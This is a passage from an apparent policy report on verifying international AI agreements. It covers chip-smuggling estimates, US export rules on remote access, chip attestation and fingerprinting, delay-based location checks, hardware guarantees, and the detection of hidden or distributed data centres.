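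Epoch AI reached this range in two ways. It first added up the chips reported in court cases and press investigations as diverted from legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method used the number of dealers in China's grey market and the volume each seemed to sell, and gave 700,000. The rough agreement between the two is reassuring, but both depend heavily on guesses about what investigators miss. For the first method, Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips.

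Two cases account for most of the documented total. In one, American prosecutors allege that people at the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia, which passed many of them on to China. Fortune (2026) reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder whom prosecutors accuse of leading the scheme, has pleaded not guilty. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

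The Megaspeed case shows the limits of stock accounting in practice. A gap of 50,000 processors justifies an investigation, but it does not prove that they went to China. CoreWeave's gap between purchases and installed processors was larger, and Epoch AI attributes it to ordinary construction delays. Investigators would need delivery records and access to warehouses to tell whether missing processors had been diverted or were still waiting to be installed.

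Customs figures offer another check because the exporting and importing countries both record the same shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although trade statistics cannot identify individual chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, also found diverted chips in public records. It considers its count almost certainly too low because it covered only six months of government records and included only chips named in the documents.

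An agreement might allow less smuggling than American export controls do. China has not agreed to those controls, and selling the restricted chips is legal there. Under an agreement, the importing state would also have to register chips and open its warehouses to inspection, so a smuggler would have to deceive two sets of officials. But if the importing government itself wanted the chips, its officials would offer little protection, and it could use the same front companies and resellers.

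### The November 2026 rule and near-term checks

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department extended its controls from shipments of chips to the use of chips already abroad. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a company headquartered in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. The limit applies to one data centre or a linked group, so it does not directly cap what a company can rent across separate sites.

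Parts of the rule resemble a chip registry. Suppliers have to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including who ultimately owns those customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre later begins to serve restricted customers above the limit, it needs new permission for chips it has already installed. If the data centre refuses to provide information on its customers, the supplier must presume a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

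The rule also covers chip factories and packaging firms, which need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless an approved or authorised company designed them, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require licences too, because the US government considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Malaysia has separately announced that its data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give investigators a second record to compare with customs data.

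The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it is too early to tell how well any of this works. The rule may also make cooperation harder. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Enforcement will depend on the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which has a small budget and outdated technology. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Avellar (2026) therefore looks for checks that the agency, exporters or accredited private auditors could introduce within about a year. Auditors would visit the riskiest sites in person and inspect others by video, which is cheaper, though an owner could stage the video or fake it with AI. Exporters would search company records for hidden owners before a sale and compare a customer's stated purpose with its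 actual business. The time a running chip takes to respond to trusted servers could show roughly where it is, but this check would reveal little about chips in a warehouse or on a ship.

Avellar accepts that smugglers could evade each of these checks but argues that the checks would still be worthwhile if they made smuggling more expensive. That is a reasonable standard for export controls, which are meant to limit a rival's supply. It is not enough for an agreement with a fixed threshold, because a Verifier has to know whether the smuggled chips are enough to break the rule.

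Avellar also suggests that export enforcement could serve as a trial for checks under a future AI agreement. The trial would leave out most of the world's chips, because nearly three-quarters of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States, where chips need no export licence. The new rule also exempts American companies' data centres in the five high-risk countries from licensing, as long as they report monthly. China would presumably want the registry to include all these chips.

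## What can a chip prove about its own location and use?

A chip registry works only if inspectors can tell one chip from another. Labels are easy to falsify, but a secret number stored inside the chip is much harder to copy. The chip can use this number to sign messages, so a Verifier who trusts the signature can find out which software the chip has loaded, where it is and, in principle, what it has been running. Many AI chips already have some of the necessary features, because cloud customers wanted protection for their data. It is far less certain that these features would be secure against a state that owned the chip and wanted to cheat.

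### A signed report from the chip

Attestation uses a pair of mathematically linked numbers called keys. The private key stays inside the chip and creates digital signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures, but not to forge them. Nvidia's H100 has keys that the manufacturer fused into the chip, as Ansari notes. The process then has four steps:

1. When the chip starts, a small permanent program checks that the system software carries an approved signature, usually the manufacturer's, and will not load software without one. Engineers call this secure boot.
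2. The chip measures the software by computing a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The Verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip combines it with the measurements in a report and signs the report with its private key. An operator cannot reuse an old report, because the random number would be wrong.
4. The Verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

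Nvidia sells chips that can do this and runs a service that checks the results. A program on the customer's server collects signed measurements from each chip and sends them to Nvidia, which compares them with reference values from its firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

A pass shows that a genuine chip had approved system software at the time of the check, but not what jobs ran on that software or whether it was still there an hour later. To cover the time between checks, Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that records any period in which the chip runs without approved software. Another option is to send queries at random times and require a quick answer, but this may be impossible at secure sites disconnected from outside networks.

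### From system software to the job itself

Confidential computing adds secrecy to attestation. Suppose a Verifier wants to test a secret model with secret questions. Both sides first inspect the program that will run the test. The Prover then encrypts the model's weights and the Verifier encrypts the questions, so that only this program, on an attested chip, can decrypt them. The chip runs the test and signs the result. If the program outputs only "pass" or "fail", the Verifier learns almost nothing about the weights, and the Prover never sees the questions, so it cannot prepare the model for them. The UK AI Security Institute has used this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

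Tests like this can run on a few chips, but a large training run uses thousands. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that confidential computing on graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip Nvidia makes, did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. In April 2026, Ansari still considered this the main limitation and judged the technology better suited to small checks on one chip than to a whole training run.

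Baker and colleagues describe how secure boot could also produce a record of each job, which they call a workload certificate. An operator loading a job would declare whether it was training or inference and where the weights and data would be in memory. The system software would compare the declaration with the code and with how data moved between chips. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly pool their updates to the weights, while inference leaves the weights unchanged. The software would then check that the model met the agreed rule, or sign a log for the Verifier to check later. The certificate might confirm that a particular model came from particular code and data. Developers have released a limited version as open-source software.

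A Prover could try to defeat this by disguising the weights or data. It might hide a forbidden model inside files that look like ordinary output, or generate training data within the cluster so that they never appear as an input. The system software would therefore have to examine the cluster's internal activity as well as its inputs and outputs. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. They also consider a cluster that mixes compliant chips with altered ones that keep no records. Compliant chips could defend against this by exchanging data only with chips that prove they run the same software.

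The Prover might also delete an incriminating certificate. To reveal such deletions, each chip could count the certificates it has issued, using a counter that can only go up. The Verifier could also compare the chip-hours available with those the certificates account for. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates account for only 6.5 million, the other 700,000 would be enough for about 10^24 FLOP at the rate used earlier. The operator might attribute the gap to repairs or idle time, and the Verifier would need some way to check.

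### Measuring distance by delay

A location check uses the same kind of signed reply but also times it. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. Radio signals travel through air at nearly the full speed of light, so a Verifier who suspects the operator has a radio link would use 1,500 km instead. Each server that receives a reply defines a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

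A fast reply can confirm that a chip is near its declared site, but a slow one cannot show that the chip has moved to a forbidden country. Operators can hold back a reply, and congestion or an indirect route can slow it down, so a reply that takes 100 milliseconds could come from a chip 10,000 km away or from one in the next building. The Verifier needs landmarks close to the declared sites and a rule for what happens when a chip's replies slow down or stop.

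Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested location checks on rented machines. They measured delays between a machine in Sofia and 30 landmarks. The tightest limit this gave on the machine's distance from any landmark was 3,168 km, which ruled out New York, Sydney and seven other false locations, but not Reykjavik. They located a machine with an Nvidia B200 much more precisely, using 169 public measurement probes around the world. They discarded one probe that recorded a physically impossible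 time. The nearest of the others recorded 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 km of that probe. Together the probes ruled out all 11 false locations and placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. For an older V100, which had no probe so close, the figure was 270 km.

The probes in the B200 test timed a connection to the host computer, not an answer from the chip. Their timings show where the chip is only if it is inside that computer, so a Verifier also needs to know which chip is answering.

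### Fingerprints instead of keys

Suppose an operator secretly moves a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur forwards the Verifier's messages to the chip and returns its answers, the detour adds about 40 milliseconds, which a nearby landmark would detect. But if the operator has extracted the chip's private key, that computer can sign the replies itself, and the chip appears never to have moved.

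*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences, which an operator cannot copy as it could a cryptographic key. In the test, the chip's processing units race to add one to a shared counter over many rounds. The order in which they reach it varies slightly from chip to chip and forms the fingerprint. The Verifier supplies a starting number, or seed, that determines which part of each unit races and how long it waits. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so an operator cannot store one and send it again. The Verifier would record fingerprints for many seeds before the chip was sold, then use a different one of those seeds for each check.

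Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, running the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they registered eight runs and tried to match the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they used the better match of the two runs.

Twenty-four chips is a small sample when a registry would have to tell millions apart. Tee and Happel say that researchers still need to find out whether fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes and years of use, and whether an attacker could simulate a chip fast enough to fake its fingerprint. Location checks are especially sensitive to speed, because the Verifier has to subtract the test's running time, about 2.9 seconds, from the total delay before calculating the distance. An operator who finished the test 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds,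 enough to move the chip 2,900 km farther away without delaying the reply.

Alpay and Alpay fingerprint a chip by measuring how long each of its processing units takes to reach different parts of its memory. One chip's fingerprint barely changed during six hours at full load and reliably distinguished it from a second chip, but the two were different models, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the harder task of telling apart two chips of the same model. Their own results are more useful for checking that a chip is the model its owner claims, because the V100, H200 and B200 each had a distinct memory layout.

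### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already uses some of these techniques. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, to verify which chips they have and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. American export officials could then audit the chips. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the world's stock, and also checks whether each one is genuine. The news site Parameter reported that the location tool combines reply times with attestation.

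The Verifier can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing any, as Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* points out. The Commerce Department's November rule addresses such rentals through licences and customer records.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would legally require checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sold abroad.

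That mechanism could be periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of an electronic check, according to the committee's text as quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman objects that owners could hide evidence before a scheduled visit, and argues that audits should come at random or at very short notice. If the department chose audits alone, the law would do little to develop the electronic checks that an international agreement might later use.

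In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But the company's announcement two weeks later makes it hard to argue that basic tracking is infeasible.

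In early December, congressional negotiators agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package with minimal changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this one.

### Reporting use and blocking it

Foster told Reuters that he originally planned a bill that would not only track chips but also prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an early draft of the Chip Security Act that did not require kill switches and left measures such as slowing chips down for later study.

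Under an agreement between states, a chip that only reports its use gives the other side evidence and leaves governments to decide how to respond. If the chip also needs permission to keep working, it can enforce the agreement, but whoever grants that permission gains power over another country's data centres.

Offline licensing is the best-known way to block use. The licensing authority issues a signed licence for a limited period or amount of computation, and the chip tracks how much remains without needing a constant internet connection. In one version that Ansari describes, an expired licence would cut the chip to 1% of its normal performance. In another, designers would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, and each would shut off an essential function when its allowance ran out. Together, the circuits would occupy less than 1% of an H100, but Ansari doubts that circuits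 this small have enough room for protection against physical attack.

Licensing can also work without giving the Verifier the power to switch off anyone's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover could issue licences from a few of its own chips while the Verifier monitored all communication with them. A secret data centre would then need licences that the Verifier could see.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could either report a chip's activity or block it. Petrie and colleagues would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt and sign records of the chip's work. Processors on many chips could combine their records into one claim, such as that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, without disclosing the exact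 figure or the model's design. If someone broke into the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the cryptographic keys and could destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a large training run that lacked a required safety test. The chip's owner, a group of states or someone in between could control the rules. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the processor might block the chip unless its owner installed a firmware update every three months or so. Whoever approves the updates could then disable chips, even if the agreement provided only for reporting.

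The table shows how Ansari rated the main mechanisms in April 2026. "Near-term" means that they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Mechanism | Reports or blocks | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks by software | Reports | Near-term |
| Attestation with existing commercial features | Reports | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Reports | Needs research |
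| Attestation of a whole AI workload | Reports | Needs research |
| FLOP counters on the chip | Reports, could also block | Needs research |
| FlexHEGs | Reports, could also block | Needs research |
| Hardware licences and off-switches | Blocks | Needs research |
| Cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties | Blocks | Speculative |

None of these reached Ansari's highest category, "currently deployable", which includes on-site inspections and cloud companies' billing records. Nvidia's programme has since brought the first two into wider commercial use, but as a defence against smugglers, not against a state that controls the data centre. Every mechanism that would measure or limit training still needs research.

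### Who holds the keys?

Nvidia designs its chips, signs their firmware and decides which measurements are correct. An American regulator might accept this, but a Chinese Verifier would have to trust an American company about American data centres. The United States would face the same problem with chips from Huawei, which has also worked on confidential computing. In either case, the designer might have built the chip to issue false reports.

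Buyers worry that a foreign chip might serve its maker's government. A hidden function, or backdoor, could send out secrets or shut the chip down in a crisis. China's main cybersecurity regulator has summoned Nvidia for questioning over concerns about verification functions, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia says that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors, and that its monitoring software can read data from a chip but not change how it works. As promised, it has published the code of the program that customers install. That should ease suspicions about the program, but the chip's circuits and firmware remain proprietary. The software was optional when Nvidia first described it, but some foreign customers now have to use it, which is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

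Baker and colleagues look for ways to use a chip without trusting its designer. States could revoke the manufacturer's signing keys and give a Verifier the authority to approve system software. Prover and Verifier could work out the correct measurements together by simulating a proper start-up in a protected environment. They could also take apart a random sample of chips, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the circuits with the published design. Specialists would then have to check that the design itself contained no backdoor. The inspection would destroy every sampled chip. It would also be slow unless teams scanned many chips in parallel, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Scanning only the security circuits would be faster.

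FlexHEGs would reduce the number of parts both sides need to trust. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes placing the guarantee processor directly in the path of the AI chip's data, possibly by replacing the part that connects the chip to the network. The Verifier would then not have to trust the AI chip's internal workings. Both governments could inspect the processor's open-source design, which would be much simpler than an H100's. They would still need to monitor its manufacture to make sure the finished part matched the design.

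### When the owner attacks the chip

The party under inspection would normally have the chip in its own building. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Such an attacker might extract a key, alter a circuit or interfere with secure boot, which would make the chip's reports worthless.

The record of similar security features is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite several cases in which individual researchers with little money defeated leading companies' protections. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Sustained effort can help. For example, publicly known methods of bypassing the iPhone's secure boot now work only on phones with years-old software. AI chips are harder to secure, partly because security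 measures can slow them down and delay their release. Engineers can often fix flaws in firmware remotely, but not flaws in the circuits.

Ansari distinguishes between companies trying to avoid rules, well-funded private groups, and states with specialist laboratories. A state could probably defeat the protections on a few chips, but modifying thousands one at a time would be impractical. A flaw hidden in the design or introduced at the factory would be more dangerous because it would affect every chip in a production run. A software attack that worked on all chips of the same model would also be more dangerous.

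For this reason Ansari favours making hardware show signs of tampering over trying to make it tamper-proof. The IAEA takes a similar approach when it puts seals on nuclear equipment. Inspectors could use the random sampling that would reveal missing chips to look for altered ones too, but they would have to recognise an alteration, and a skilled attacker would try to leave no trace.

Signs of tampering are useful only against a state that wants to hide its violation. Petrie and Aarne point out that a state might break the seals openly and use its chips as it likes. A promise about future use would therefore need an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can get past the controls. An enclosure that only shows damage would be enough for a record of past use.

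### Chips that already exist

Most of the hardware proposals would not help verify chips already in use. Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but provides attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Hopper chips have the necessary features, and Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* explains that attestation of a single chip works the same way on Hopper and Blackwell. Many earlier chips have no comparable features. Software fingerprints might help with these, since Alpay and Alpay's method worked on a V100, but a fingerprint shows only which chip is responding, not what it has been used for.

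Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Engineers could instead add a guarantee processor and an enclosure to existing servers, although Petrie and Aarne warn that these might be easier for an attacker to detach than built-in parts. States could also leave the chips unchanged and monitor them from outside with network taps or analogue sensors.

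Petrie and Aarne estimate that if states waited for new chips with built-in guarantee processors, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier of AI development. This includes one to four years to change the designs and about three to four years for newer chips to make the old ones uncompetitive. Old chips would remain a problem for longer under a strict agreement, because even a small cluster of them could exceed a low threshold, however far they fell behind the newest chips.

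## Can undeclared data centres be found?

A chip's security features help only if the Verifier knows the chip exists. A state that wanted to cheat could install unregistered chips at an undeclared site, which the Verifier would first have to find. The largest AI data centres would be very hard to hide because they draw as much power as a small city, turn nearly all of it into heat and take many months to build. Small ones look like any other commercial building. How much that matters depends on how much computation the agreement allows.

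### What gives a large site away

From above, a data centre can look much like a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group compiles its catalogue of AI data centres, lists three features that together tell them apart. Cooling units, which look like rows of boxes with fans on top, stand on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in lines along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States the substation is usually an open slab with boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside its own building.

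The cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of a site's size. Epoch AI counts the units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and works back to the power of the computers inside. It then divides by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and network:

number of chips ≈ power of the computers ÷ power per chip

Epoch AI estimated the capacity of a Google data centre in Omaha at 210.5 MW from its seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, though it had tuned the model partly on the same data. The method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling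 towers.

Outsiders can make such estimates in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, using satellite images, company statements and what is known about Huawei's chips.

Construction is the easiest stage to watch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of servers the builders have planned for. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks at data centres, because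 an owner might hide an undeclared cluster inside a declared site.

A Verifier could observe some of these signs from orbit or from abroad, but would need the host state's help with others.

| Sign | How a Verifier could observe it | Is the host's cooperation necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling units, generators, substations, power lines | Satellite images | No |
| The same equipment in finer detail | Aircraft or drones | Yes, for access to airspace |
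| Construction | Satellite images taken over months | No |
| Heat from roofs and cooling units | Thermal satellites | No |
| Electricity use | Utility records | Yes |
| Vibration and noise | Sensors close to the site | Yes, unless placed secretly |
| Purchases of chips and other equipment | Records of suppliers and banks | Only for records held in the host state |
| Knowledge of staff | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Largely |
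| Knowledge of staff | National intelligence | No |

Thermal satellites are the least proven of these. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can resolve details as small as 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it would probably detect heat from data centres, but leaves testing this to future research.

### The ten-megawatt line

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the outward signs of a data centre become harder to see as the site gets smaller. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into roughly 2,000 square metres but must remove about 10 MW of heat, which usually takes tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A row of towers beside such a small building is suspicious, because among American commercial buildings, 3% of those of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

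A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are still mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence for the size at which data centres become detectable comes from a single classifier for satellite images, which Joshua Clymer released in 2025. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence that it cannot find small sites, because a classifier that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The sample also contained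 nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one open analysis, which shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

Searching a whole country may also be harder than recognising data centres in a sample. The Federation of American Scientists is more sceptical. It considers satellite images better suited to following construction at a known site than to finding an unknown one, and warns that even very large data centres may look too generic to identify without a prior lead. It describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. False alarms would be a particular problem. If a search covered 100,000 industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to rule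 out 1,000 sites.

Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres shows how much a research group can find using public sources. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the catalogue in November 2025 with 13 American sites. By July 2026, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had located facilities that held 15% of the world's 20.2 million known frontier chips. *AI data centers* records that the catalogue covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity by September, and 46% by 3 December. The 90% confidence interval for the last figure is 30% to 79%.

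The missing half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and says it may miss many data centres under 100 MW. But the sites it has found are weak evidence about secret ones, because the search usually begins with a company announcement, a news story or a permit, and a government building in secret would try to avoid all three.

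Electricity use offers a partly independent check. A data centre's demand stays high and flat through the night, when most commercial buildings use much less power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that satellite images already show the transmission lines serving aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which have similar power needs. It adds that states could share electricity data more readily than most intelligence, because the data are less sensitive.

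A steady load does not identify an AI data centre, however. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of them far larger than 10 MW, and smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night. Some 10,000 to 30,000 labelled data centres are above 0.1 MW, or about 100 H100-equivalents, and millions of shops, cold stores and offices use similar amounts of power. Electricity records are most useful in combination with images, because a building that looks ordinary but draws 10 MW around the clock is worth inspecting.

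### Sites that someone tries to hide

All these estimates assume that the owner does not try to hide the data centre. Without that assumption, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They stress that the uncertainty is large. Using chip accounting, they estimate that the largest hidden cluster could contain at most roughly a million chips, but that figure depends on their guess about how many of today's untraced chips investigators could link to an owner.

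Some data centres already lack the usual signs for commercial reasons. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips generate more heat in less space. A state could also generate its own electricity, which would keep the site out of utility records. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply.

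Underground sites avoid most satellite detection once they are complete. Excavation is visible but may look like any other tunnelling. Ground sensors could pick up vibration from the cooling machinery, but only if someone already knew roughly where to put them, and damping could weaken the signal.

The seabed is a less likely hiding place. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found that satellites would probably not detect the heat from a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents in most open coastal water, because the sea disperses it. But building and maintaining the site would be much harder to conceal. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them able to lay the power cables such a site would need, and monitors can track them. Large training runs also need constant repairs. Meta's Llama 3 training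 run, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues therefore expect a state to prefer an underground site or a disguised industrial building, where technicians can walk in.

Hiding a data centre from one detection method can make it easier to find with another. Baker and colleagues point out that a state building underwater might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of it, and that an underground or disguised site would probably cost more than an ordinary one and involve more people, any of whom could reveal it.

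### How large a site has to be to matter

Whether a Verifier can accept being unable to detect sites below 10 MW depends on what a site of that size could do. The table applies the earlier calculation to four sizes of site, again assuming that chips reach 40% of their top speed.

| H100s at the site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |
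| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |

The difficulty of finding small data centres is tolerable under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because a state would need something like 100,000 H100s to break the limit within a year, and a site that large is difficult to hide. Under a limit of 10^24, a thousand chips would be enough for a violation every month, and the building that housed them could not be reliably distinguished from a hospital using satellite images or electricity records. Even a hundred chips in a shipping container could break that limit within a year. A limit of 10^26 is a difficult middle case, because 10,000 chips could break it in about ten months and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of that size.

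These times are probably too long, because they are based on 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI believes that most leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. Using 8-bit numbers would halve every figure in the table.

Better algorithms also reduce the size of site that a Verifier has to worry about. At the threefold annual gain in efficiency mentioned earlier:

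chips needed after t years = chips needed today ÷ 3^t

A project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. To keep covering the same capability, the agreement would have to lower its threshold at the same rate, and the search would have to extend to smaller sites, which are easier to hide. An agreement that also restricted research might slow this down. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that efficiency would grow by 50% a year under a strict regime. The fall from 100,000 chips to 10,000 would then take nearly six years. More efficient chips also make sites easier to hide, because they do more computation per megawatt.

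This creates a problem even if tracking of new chips works perfectly. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that a Verifier would then have to search only for chips that a state had hidden before the agreement began. Although that stock could not grow, it could become more dangerous. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after two years 5,000 hidden chips could train a model that would have needed 45,000 at the start.

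### Training spread over many sites

The discussion so far has assumed that a violation takes place in one building. Rahman finds that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold by spreading the work across many sites, each too small to be monitored under any proposal. The estimates for the largest runs are uncertain because they go far beyond anything developers have publicly demonstrated. But the problem is serious for an agreement with a low threshold, since better satellite images would not help much in finding such small sites.

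In reply, Rahman proposes looking for the chips, the money and the people instead of the buildings. Spreading the work across sites wastes some computation, so the developer needs more chips than it would at a single site and has more trouble obtaining them outside a registry. The purchases would run from millions to billions of dollars. Banks already look for customers who split a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid reporting rules, and auditors could look for chip orders split in the same way. A scattered operation also needs more staff to install and repair the machines.

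Short-notice inspections could also help, because evidence at one site might lead inspectors to others in the same network. They would have to visit several suspected sites at once, or the rest of the network could keep operating. The United States and Russia began inspecting each other's nuclear bases at short notice in 2011 under the New START treaty, which allowed each side up to 18 visits a year. The visits stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty has since expired.

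Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. Whistleblower programmes score high against private groups but low against states, and inspections score in the middle against both. These are one researcher's judgements, but the pattern is plausible because a government can silence its staff and falsify its records more easily than a company can.

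### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

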